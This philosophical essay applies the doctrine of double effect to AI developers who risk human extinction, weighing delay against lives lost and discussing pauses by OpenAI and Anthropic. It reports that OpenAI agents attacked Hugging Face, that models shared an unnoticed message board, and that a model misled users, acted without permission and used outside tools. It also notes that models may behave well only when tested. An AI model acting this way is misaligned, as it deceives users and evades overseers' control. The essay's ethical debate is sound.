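Somebody who had never heard of double effect could weigh the Trinity test in much the same way. The philosophers Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre have objected for this reason that the doctrine adds nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument, the proportionality condition is too vague to decide anything until we add more specific principles about when people may cause harm. Those principles then provide the whole justification for the act, and none of them comes from double effect.

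The encyclopedia's examples support this. The patient's consent helps justify the deathbed dose of morphine, but consent doesn't naturally fit into a comparison of harms and benefits. The rules of humanitarian law published by the Red Cross require commanders to take constant care to spare civilians and to warn them of attacks when circumstances permit. Philosophers who defend the tactical bomber rarely mention that he may have had a duty to warn the people living beside the factory.

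The objection seems right about the healer. To find out whether she may switch on her machine, we had to ask how many people it might save, who would benefit and whether future generations count. We learned only that we had to ask these questions from the fact that she doesn't intend anyone's death. The same is true of AI developers who merely foresee the danger.

Our opinion of someone's reasons can influence whether we call a harm intended, as in the case of Knobe's chairman. In the encyclopedia's example, a driver saves a rare wildflower by turning a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. Many of us want to say that he killed the workman on purpose, but he didn't need the workman to die, so the death was a side effect that he caused for a ridiculous reason.

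Davis and McIntyre's objection is much weaker when someone does intend the harm. Suppose a successionist finds a machine that would cure every disease and has a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone. He doesn't care about the cures. He chooses the machine because it might kill everyone, and he can't get anything deadlier. The expected deaths come to less than a hundredth of one person, so if proportion were all that mattered, he could go ahead. An absolutist says he may not, and her answer rests entirely on the condition on intention. Cataldo defends the doctrine along these lines. He regards it as a threshold test, not a complete moral theory, and holds that a single defect makes an act wrong.

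One may doubt the absolutist's answer, since refusing the successionist's machine would mean giving up a cure for every disease. But even if double effect gives the wrong answer here, it still makes a difference to the verdict.

On the secular version, intention also affects how the good is weighed against the harm. Someone who holds this view might allow the healer to cause 8.2 million expected deaths as a side effect if her cures would save twenty million people, but refuse the successionist the same machine unless it would save billions. In *Double Effect Reasoning*, Helen Watt makes the related point that in medicine a side effect can be morally conclusive when combined with certain intentions.

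## The duty to reduce the risk, and what AI developers have done

A developer with a good enough reason for risking extinction still acts wrongly if she could have achieved the same good with less risk. Under double effect, she also has a *duty to reduce harm* by taking safer routes to the same good and accepting burdens to reduce the side effect.

Aquinas covered part of this duty with his rule that a man may use no more force than he needs to defend himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general modern requirement that agents must consider less harmful alternatives and try to minimize the harm they foresee.

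In 1977 Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also be willing to run extra risks themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. Suppose a tactical bomber attacking a factory can fly high, out of reach of the enemy's guns, or low, where he is more likely to miss the nearby houses but may be hit. Aquinas's rule doesn't clearly require him to fly low, since he may need the height to survive. Walzer's rule does, though it doesn't specify how low. There must be some limit to the risk he has to accept, because if he had to accept every danger that might spare somebody, he could never fly at all. That limit presumably rises with the number of people endangered, which in the case of extinction is everyone.

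A judge could ask a developer whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit, whether waiting would lower the risk, who bears the burden of caution, and who checks that the developer is taking it.

Walzer's rule would require the healer to use a program that only predicts how drugs behave instead of her machine if the program could give her most of the cures, even though she would lose the rest and perhaps a fortune. She and her investors would pay for more people to test the machine, but delaying it would also harm the sick, and Walzer's rule is about sacrifices of one's own. She therefore needs to know how much a delay would harm other people.

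### The price of a year

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If the healer's machine would prevent all of them and she waits a year, 62 million people die whom she could have saved. That is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, a 0.76% chance of killing everyone also means 62 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore breaks even in expected deaths if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.24%.

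No machine would prevent every death, and the figure falls in proportion.

| Share of deaths the machine would prevent | Lives lost by waiting a year | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| One in ten | 6.2 million | 0.076 points |
| One in a hundred | 620,000 | 0.0076 points |

The figure falls further if the cures are uncertain, and an even chance of success halves it. Counting years of life instead of lives divides it by four if a cure adds ten years on average and extinction takes away forty. This correction disappears if the machine could make old people young again, because they would then have as much to lose as anyone. The calculation also treats a death from disease like a death from the machine, although many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save him.

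The healer's total risk is only 0.1 percentage points. Even if waiting would remove it completely, she should wait no more than about seven weeks if her machine would prevent every death, or sixteen months if it would prevent one in ten. A developer who faces a 10% risk has much more to gain from waiting. Suppose each year of safety research would halve the risk. The first year cuts it by 5 points, the second by 2.5 and the third by 1.25, and each is worth the wait even if the machine would prevent every death. The fourth cuts it by only about 0.6, so the developer should stop waiting after three years. If the machine would prevent one death in ten, the developer should wait seven years.

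### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom has analysed the timing of AI development in detail, and he favours moving fairly quickly. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die while waiting.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they have 1,400, because rejuvenation would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever 1,400 × (1 − *x*) is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

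This figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is short if safety research goes very quickly, because the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects the quickest progress just after researchers have a superintelligent system to study, so he recommends building one quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full release.

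His work also contains a good argument for a safer route. Suppose ordinary medicine, or AI built only for medicine, would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence for fifty years, because people would be no more likely to die in that time than they now are in ten years. A developer who cites 170,000 deaths a day as her reason for hurrying should therefore be especially keen on narrower tools that would reduce those deaths.

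The 97% figure is hard to take seriously as a moral limit. By the same arithmetic, a treatment that killed 97% of people immediately and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would be acceptable, because the average would still be above 40 years. Hardly anyone would call that fair. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that important factors outside his models would affect which timing is best overall.

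In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this warning inadequate because policymakers may follow the numbers and forget the qualification. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom Häggström cares about, and most of what living people want apart from long and pleasant lives for themselves. He thinks an ordinary person would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but probably a good one.

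### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The argument so far depends on how much a delay would lower the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why a delay might not lower the risk at all. A powerful model is dangerous for as long as people use it, and each step up to a stronger model brings new dangers, however slowly a company takes it. A company that only slows down takes the same steps and spends more months exposed to each model. Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn how to make the models safe.

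Gan illustrates this with a scenario built on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the last stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan then imagines a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year before following its original development path. Because computing power quadruples in a year, the company then needs only an eighth of its chips for that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from five years of service.

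That is a fall of 67 percentage points. At 62 million deaths a year, a fall of only 0.76 points in the risk of extinction would justify the delay. Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, but if even one such catastrophe in ten did, the fall in extinction risk would still be nearly nine times what is needed.

These numbers depend on the assumption about safety research, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep the danger below Gan's chosen limit, roughly 1% a month, without a delay of more than a year. Still, a developer who claims that waiting is pointless is claiming that safety research doesn't work, which is a poor defence of a plan to build the machine anyway. A developer who does pause should be able to say what her staff learned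 during the delay.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release to strengthen security and monitoring, according to a Bulgarian news report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The company also said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control. Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) links the pause to dangers that OpenAI had found in its next model, Astra.

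The pause passes the delay test easily. Even if it delayed a cure for everything by two weeks, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points would make up for that delay. It also shows that a leading company can stop without ruining itself, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and called it the smartest model in the world. But an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release had played the main part in the July attack, and a pause on models meant for release didn't obviously address that kind of danger.

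In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks, but more often misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes started work without permission and tried to use outside tools when this could have been unsafe.

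This is better evidence of care than the August pause, because a test result changed a decision that mattered to the company. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. Walzer's requirement applies most clearly when a company gives up a gain for the sake of caution, and it is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up here.

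OpenAI didn't abandon the model either, and intends to train the same base further and use it for new models. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A high bar for shipping protects customers, but a system that can break out of a test can do harm before it is shipped. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause before release has the same problem, since the pause helps only if the company can contain the finished system.

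OpenAI's other step in September addressed the problem more directly, since precautions should be taken inside the company if the danger starts there. OpenAI halted training of some of its most advanced models, though not GPT-6.1 Astra, while it investigated a series of incidents. According to InfoCity, it also introduced a new system for monitoring its agents and required its engineers to take stricter precautions during tests.

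### Who checks

OpenAI decided on each of these pauses and decides when they end. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives a reason for unease about that in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He notes that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. People who missed this for months may also miss the next problem, however sincerely they want to find it.

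Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A clever model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, so the testers have to trust the model they are testing. He recalls that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found the model "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own and called for further research, but that OpenAI released the model alongside the report anyway.

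Bostrom is more hopeful about tests, but the ones in his model are weak too. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so it has about an even chance of passing three in a row. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company can count on it to do so again when a model is more profitable and its faults are less obvious.

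Gan discusses an obvious remedy, proposed by the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors would enforce a limit on each company's monthly risk. The assessors would face the same technical difficulties as the company's own staff and would need access to its unreleased models, but they wouldn't lose money by finding a problem.

### Anthropic's policy and the calls to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

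A critic can fairly say that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as keeping it was becoming a serious disadvantage. Walzer asks people to accept losses to reduce the harm they foresee, and losing ground to a competitor is exactly the kind of loss he had in mind. Anthropic's best defence is that the duty requires accepting losses only when doing so reduces harm. If its rivals would carry on at the same speed with less care, pausing alone might set it back a long way and make nobody safer. Whether that is so depends on how its rivals would actually behave. But the new policy leaves Anthropic to judge both how safe its models are and how far ahead it is, and it has a financial interest in both judgments.

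The calls in September to slow down were an attempt to avoid this problem. Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, Altman and Musk all urged a slower pace. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Clark, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could provide a year or two for safety work.

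Someone who says this in public has already answered one of the judge's questions, because he believes that a slower route to the cures would be safer and would take a year or two longer. Even assuming AI would prevent every death, the delay calculation implies that a two-year delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. Anyone who puts the danger at 10% or more and thinks the extra time would help substantially should think the delay well worthwhile.

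Asking for the bargain doesn't mean he has done his duty. Signing a statement takes little effort, and Trump, whose government he was addressing, told the United Nations on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". But the signatories may still have been sincere. A factory owner may sincerely want a law that makes every factory fit filters, yet not fit them on her own because cheaper competitors would put her out of business and go on polluting. We should ask whether she has fitted all the filters she can afford in the meantime.

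### "Others will build it anyway"

The most common defence of continuing to develop AI is that it would be useless for a developer to stop alone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi reads Amodei as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless.

If a developer intends to kill people, an absolutist won't accept the defence that someone else would have done the same. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client would have found someone else. The defence is stronger when the harm is a side effect, because a developer's part in a danger is easier to justify if the danger will be exactly the same whatever she does.

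A developer's decision to build usually changes the risk, even if a rival would build anyway. Suppose the rival's machine has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and hers has an independent 5% chance. If she builds hers as well, the total risk rises to 9.75%. Stopping could also delay the danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A single company would gain less time, because its competitors at home may be only a little behind.

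*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and warns that a race would erode safety practices. If this is right, an American developer who speeds up for fear of Chinese competition may prompt China to start racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains what keeps such a race going. Suppose every company believes that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. Each company then faces the same risk whether it wins or loses, so only the prize for winning affects its decision to race. The same reasoning applies if the chance is 90%, so a greater danger doesn't deter any of them.

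The problem with this argument is its assumption that somebody will certainly build advanced AI. If one company's stopping gave even a modest chance that nobody would build it, or that everyone would take longer, the danger would again weigh heavily against building it. Each company that goes ahead also helps make the assumption true for the others. Five companies may each be right that the other four will go ahead, but together they are responsible for the danger that each blames on the rest.

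An international agreement would remove developers' excuse that a competitor would build superintelligence if they stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China halt the development of superintelligence and restrict research that could lead to it, possibly for decades. It concedes that neither government was worried enough to agree as of mid-2025, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

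The delay calculation applies here too. A five-year delay could mean up to 310 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 3.8 percentage points. A thirty-year delay could mean up to 1.9 billion such deaths and would need to lower the risk by about 23 points, or 2.3 points if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. Someone who counts only people now alive could therefore support a five-year delay on a fairly modest estimate of the danger, but would need to be much more worried about extinction, or much less hopeful about the cures, to support a thirty-year one.

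### Joining to make it safer

A developer may go further and claim that the world is safer because she is also building AI. Suppose a firm is about to carry poison through a town in a leaking tank. If a more careful firm takes over the contract and uses a sound tank, the town is better off, even though the careful firm now endangers it.

This argument holds if the careful firm replaces a careless one, but AI companies don't usually replace each other. Suppose the existing companies together have a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a careful newcomer adds an independent 6%. The total rises to 15.4%. To keep the total from exceeding 10%, the newcomer must reduce the others' risk to about 4.3% by showing them better methods, hiring away their more reckless engineers or persuading governments to act.

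Anthropic hopes to do something like this by making careful work profitable. There is some evidence that companies copy each other. Häggström notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all adopted similar frameworks for testing dangerous abilities, and Altman endorsed the slowdown that Anthropic's leaders proposed in September. But Häggström thinks the frameworks don't work, so spreading them may not have achieved much. Competitors also seem to have made Anthropic less strict when it changed its policy in February. Nobody can observe what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed, so any claim that it has raised or lowered the total risk is a guess.

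A judge can observe whether the careful firm really uses the sound tank. If a company says it joined the race to make AI safer, it should be more willing than its rivals to lose money, customers or its lead for the sake of safety; otherwise it is just another company in the race. Similarly, an engineer who takes a job at an AI company because someone worse would otherwise take it should be able to say what she would refuse to do there, and should then refuse to do it, since doing whatever her replacement would have done makes nobody safer.

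### Consent

Bostrom's heart patient chooses his own operation, but an AI developer is more like a surgeon who operates on eight billion people at once, many of whom feel well and some of whom have said no. Bostrom recognizes that their interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. But Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions asking the people affected.

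It isn't obvious how to ask the people at risk for their consent. A patient can refuse medical treatment. But if each person on Earth could veto a technology, one person could stop anything that affected the whole world, and Häggström thinks this would bring technological progress to a halt. If a majority decides instead, some people face the danger without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call that informed consent. Häggström settles for approval by a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which voters understand the issue and AI risk is a central question, but nothing like this has happened.

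A majority vote wouldn't make the risk proportionate, since voters can be reckless too. But it is relevant to who may take a risk on other people's behalf. The owner of an AI company is probably the wrong person to decide this alone, even if she is as afraid of dying as everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

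### The encyclical

The Catholic Church, whose theologians developed double effect, has addressed AI in other terms. The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, May 2026) treats AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and discusses responsibility for it along with transparency and governance.

Before he turns to AI, the pope sets out the principles of Catholic social teaching: the common good, the universal destination of goods (the goods of the earth are for everyone), subsidiarity (decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them), solidarity and social justice. Double effect, which is not among them, is a test for one person's act, whereas these principles concern how a society shares its goods and power. A Catholic developer therefore has reason to ask whether a decision that affects everyone should be hers at all, as well as whether her intentions are good and her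 risk is proportionate.

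## Whether intention should settle what is permitted

A judge can assess how much danger a developer creates, what good might come of it and how hard she has tried to make it safer, all without asking what she intends. Under double effect, her intention matters too, and sometimes it decides the case. This can look strange in the case of the three builders, whose machines carry the same risk and the same hope of cures. The people in danger have no obvious reason to care which builder turns on the machine. Yet an absolutist says that the successionist may not turn it on for any benefit, while the healer may if her cures are worth the risk.

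The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticism Moschella reports, thinks the usual examples hide this problem because they differ in more than the agent's intention. When he holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in what is permissible.

Many philosophers now agree with him. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, recalls that until about forty years earlier, philosophers generally agreed that intention was relevant to permissibility. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* from 2000 to 2007, he read papers by younger philosophers who dismissed double effect in a footnote.

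### Looking inward

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks in advance whether he may bomb a military building beside a children's hospital. Suppose we answer that he may if he would be aiming at the building, but not if at the children. Thomson called this a "queer performance" because it tells the pilot to examine his own intentions to find out whether the raid is permitted.

Scanlon gives a similar example in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy). A commander describes a planned raid to the Prime Minister. It would destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, whose deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. If the commander asks whether the raid is permissible, she will presumably ask how much the plant matters and how many people will die. She won't say that the answer depends on whether he would be killing the civilians on purpose.

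Thomson also discussed a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious fault in her, but it would be absurd to make the patient wait until a doctor with better intentions comes on duty. The successionist's case can look similar. If he is the only person who can run the machine, and the cures are worth the risk, then forbidding him to switch it on means that sick people die because of his reasons.

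Scanlon still has to explain why intention seems to matter so much. He compares two decisions about a drug. In the first, doctors have only enough of the drug to save either one patient or five others, and they save the five. In the second, there is no shortage, but the doctors withhold the drug from a patient so that he dies in time for them to give his organs to five people who need them. Nearly everyone accepts the first decision and rejects the second, although in both cases the doctors don't give the one patient the drug. It is natural to say that only the second group of doctors intends the patient's death.

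On Scanlon's account, doctors who let a patient die for his organs act wrongly because they have no good enough reason to deny him the drug. The duty to help him can have an exception when other patients need the same drug, but not when they need his organs. Scanlon argues that we mistake this for a point about intention because we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how someone decided. When we judge these doctors' decision, we find that they treated the need for organs as a reason to withhold the drug when it wasn't one.

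If this is right, the successionist may switch on his machine whenever the healer may, since his act would produce the same cures that justify hers. His act would then be permissible even though his reason for it is appalling. Scanlon can still say that his act means something different from hers to the people it endangers. In *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Wołk (2025) thinks Scanlon's framework is a workable alternative to the doctrine. The framework separates an act's permissibility from its meaning and the blame it deserves.

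McMahan replies that believers in double effect never told people to use introspection to decide what is permissible. A pilot who wants to do right usually hasn't formed an intention until he knows whether he may go ahead, so he would find none if he looked. If he has already decided to terrorize the enemy, his question is whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and we can sensibly tell him no. McMahan adds that people thought a bad intention could make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but few have ever thought a good intention could make a wrong act permissible.

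Examining one's own intentions is not always odd, either. Holton approaches double effect through moral resolutions, which help people resist lapses from their standards. Someone who has resolved never to aim at a death has to check her aims from time to time, much as someone who has given up drinking might ask himself why he is walking past the pub.

These replies deal with the pilot better than with the successionist. The successionist can't change his reasons just because we disapprove of them, so an absolutist has to tell him to hand the switch to somebody else, or to leave the machine off if there is nobody else. That is a real drawback, but the medical case makes it look worse than it is, because eight billion people didn't ask for the machine the way the patient asked for the drug.

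Scanlon's diagnosis, that we confuse judgments of acts with judgments of how people decide, also fits some cases badly. Suppose a pilot bombs an important factory without considering the people who live nearby, while a terror bomber agonizes for weeks and kills as few civilians as he can. The first pilot's deliberation is arguably much worse. Yet many of us think that his raid was permissible and the terror raid was not, which is hard to explain if we are confusing the two kinds of judgment.

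### What the victims can object to

Frances Kamm, whom McMahan quotes, makes the objection from the victims' side. If a tactical bomber may drop these bombs, the people below have no right that a terror bomber not drop them merely because his reasons are bad. They can't base a complaint on what will happen to them, because the same thing would happen either way.

Warren Quinn thought victims of intended harm have a ground for complaint, because people's rights against intended harm are stronger than their rights against harm that is only foreseen. His definition of direct agency covers cases in which an agent makes other people serve his purposes. A terror bomber treats civilians as if they existed for his use, which is something he does to them as well as a fact about his mind.

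This describes the threatener well, since he uses everybody as a hostage. It fits the successionist less neatly, because he has no use for us and wants us out of the way. Quinn counted both as direct agency but thought exploiting people was worse than removing them as obstacles. Someone who thinks the successionist is the worst of the three builders will need a further reason.

McMahan defends Quinn by showing what else Kamm's objection would rule out. In his example, a murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop her only by firing a gun that would break several of your bones, so you aren't required to. Then you realize that the man's organs could save several people, but that the murderer may damage them. You shoot the man in the head yourself, and firing the gun breaks your bones.

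Most of us think this is wrong. But the man would have died at the same time anyway, so your shooting him doesn't leave him worse off. If he still has a right that *you* not kill him, rights can depend on facts about the agent. Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die, so they can't reject Quinn's view merely because it depends on such facts. The example won't persuade someone who thinks killing and letting die are equally bad. It also doesn't prove that intention is one of the facts that matter, though it removes a common reason for thinking intention couldn't be.

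Nagel argues from the agent's point of view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a man whose friends lie badly injured after a car crash. The man could get a car by twisting a child's arm until the child's grandmother gives in. If he does this and the child isn't in enough pain to move her, he has a reason to twist harder. Nagel says such an action is *guided* by evil. We ought to be repelled by evil and try to get rid of it, but someone who aims at it has to keep it at the level he needs. The successionist has to maintain the danger to humanity in the same way, and so, within limits, does the threatener.

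Thomson could agree that all this explains what is repulsive about the successionist and still deny that it makes his act impermissible. The two sides may disagree about what moral rules are for. If the rules are mainly for assessing what happens to people, his aim seems irrelevant once we know the risk. But a rule against pursuing innocent deaths is as basic as any rule could be if moral rules are mainly for guiding what people pursue and avoid.

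### How an aim changes the odds

Nagel's description also suggests a practical reply. The three builders start with the same risk, but their risks are unlikely to stay equal. Suppose engineers find five changes that would each halve the danger and five that would each double it. The healer makes the changes that reduce the danger, the successionist makes those that increase it, and the threatener makes none.

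| Builder | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| Threatener | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Successionist | 3.2% | 256 million |

After these choices, the successionist's machine is about a thousand times as dangerous as the healer's. The figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who regret causing a harm can be expected to avoid or minimise it. It also suggests that Aquinas's rule on self-defence may have been meant to address this difference, because a man who aims to kill will be more vicious than self-defence requires.

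It is reasonable to consider a developer's aims when deciding whether to fund her, hire her or let her run a laboratory, because we can't foresee every decision she will make. Someone who wants human extinction will use her discretion to make it more likely.

But this treats intention only as evidence of risk. Thomson and Scanlon can accept that without changing their minds, since they never denied that a person's aims can be evidence of how dangerous they are. Nor does the evidence always favour the builder with the better aim. A healer who is desperate to save her mother may skip tests, while an incompetent successionist may never make his machine any deadlier. If aims matter only as evidence, we should prefer the successionist whenever he is the safer of the two.

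To see whether intention matters in itself, we have to remove its effect on the odds of extinction. Suppose the machine is sealed so that nobody can alter it, and the builder will do nothing more to it after pressing its only button. An absolutist still says that the successionist may not press the button, because he would be trying to kill everyone. Scanlon would judge the successionist's act by the same reasons as the healer's.

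Many people will side with the absolutist here, but their reaction is weak evidence. In ordinary life, people's aims affect what they do next, so it is hard to stop expecting the successionist to tamper with something, even though the story says he can't. The practical reply therefore explains why a society should watch for people who aim at extinction, but it doesn't justify an absolute prohibition, for which an absolutist needs Quinn's argument or Nagel's.

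### Too lenient on large risks

A different critic objects that double effect can forbid a tiny risk while allowing a far larger one. Suppose a successionist has a machine with a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, or eight expected deaths. The doctrine forbids him to use it, without exception. A developer who wants only cures has a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or 1.6 billion expected deaths. Her risk is two hundred million times greater, yet the doctrine allows her to take it if she has a proportionate reason. If we could stop only one of them, we should obviously stop her. Smith's example of two neighbours supports the same objection on a smaller scale. We may use force against the one who plays low-risk Russian roulette for a slice of toast, but not against the one who makes toast in the hope of killing someone.

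An absolutist can reply that the doctrine doesn't rank acts by how bad they are. Telling a small lie and starting a reckless war may both be wrong, and a person who thinks lying is absolutely forbidden can still think the war is far worse. The doctrine also doesn't permit the 20% risk merely by allowing it to be weighed against the benefits. Cures would almost never justify such a risk, but it might be justified if humanity already faced a greater one. If an asteroid had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a device would cut the total risk to 20%, we would want the doctrine to permit using the device.

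That answers the complaint about the verdicts, but the person weighing the risks often wants to go ahead, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is easier to skew an estimate than to get around a ban. The absolutist's strictest rule, the ban on intending extinction, applies to successionists, and there may be very few of them. People who mean well are a far more common danger.

### A right not to be endangered

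One way to strengthen the barrier is to say that each person has a right that others not put her in danger, whatever their aims. Smith discusses a version by the philosopher David McCarthy on which any risk of harm, however small, infringes this right. On that view, the developer with the 20% machine infringes the rights of eight billion people, but so does anyone who imposes a one in a billion risk of extinction. Even a man making toast infringes his neighbours' rights, because he puts them at some small risk.

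McCarthy avoids forbidding people to make toast by holding that a good enough reason can override a right. For example, if I fall suddenly ill and can survive only by taking a drug from your large stockpile, I may take it without your permission. This is sensible, but it requires weighing reasons against rights, which the absolutist hoped to avoid. Critics also complain that it weakens rights, since a right offers little protection if someone's wish for toast can override it.

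Robert Nozick held that one may not infringe a person's right even to reduce the total number of infringements, except possibly to avert "catastrophic moral horror". He suggested that roulette differs from mining or running trains because it has no value for society and isn't an important part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast wouldn't become like roulette if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that low-risk roulette wouldn't become acceptable if a town made it a treasured custom. By the same reasoning, making its products popular can't give an AI company a right to endanger people.

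Someone could limit the right to large risks, but would then need a threshold, or a measure such as Smith's that doesn't use probability.

Smith's account of the marks of a right suggests a more modest proposal. He thinks that no amount of pleasure can justify infringing someone's right, and that others may use force to prevent the infringement. An absolutist could apply the same rules to serious dangers. The developer with the 20% machine could then count the lives she might save, but not the fun of using her product or (if the absolutist extends the idea) her investors' profits. The state could also stop her before anything went wrong. This still doesn't forbid every 20% risk, but it prevents her from using the goods most likely to tempt her as a justification.

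*A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari, 2024) describes several explanations of why a risk can wrong people even if it never causes harm. John Oberdiek's is that putting someone at risk takes away some of her safe options and so interferes with her autonomy. This explanation suits extinction risk, because a person can avoid a street where someone is shooting but can't move away from a machine that endangers the whole planet.

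But a developer's evidence may mislead her. Suppose it gives a 20% chance of disaster, but the machine is in fact harmless. Nobody has lost a safe option, yet she still acts wrongly if she switches it on for a trivial reason. Maheshwari prefers to say that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong, whether or not anyone dies. This also explains why a risk is more wrong when the possible harm is worse. But she accepts that the benefits of driving can outweigh the reasons against its risks. So an absolutist can know why endangering people is wrong without knowing when it is forbidden regardless of the benefits.

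### A ban on doing harm

An absolutist could instead drop intention and forbid *doing* harm, while permitting people to *allow* it. This ban applies to the developer if her machine kills us, even though she wanted only cures. It also avoids forbidding every option, since a doctor with too little medicine doesn't kill the patients she can't treat.

The ban can restrain people beforehand only if it also covers risks of doing harm. Shelly Kagan pointed out that such a ban could forbid most of ordinary life. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a more surprising route, without requiring an absolute ban. It assumes only the common view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than both reasons against allowing it and reasons to provide equal benefits.

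They begin with a drive to the supermarket. By joining the traffic, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, so each trip has a significant chance of changing which child is born. That child grows up, delays other people and has children of her own. The average American motorist is in three or four accidents over a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal one. Over the generations, your trip will lead to many deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and will probably prevent about as many.

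The deaths and rescues would cancel out if they counted equally, but on the common view they don't. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice that earn you a dollar when you roll them. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. Most people who believe in a constraint against harming would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. But driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice again and again, with groceries in place of the dollar.

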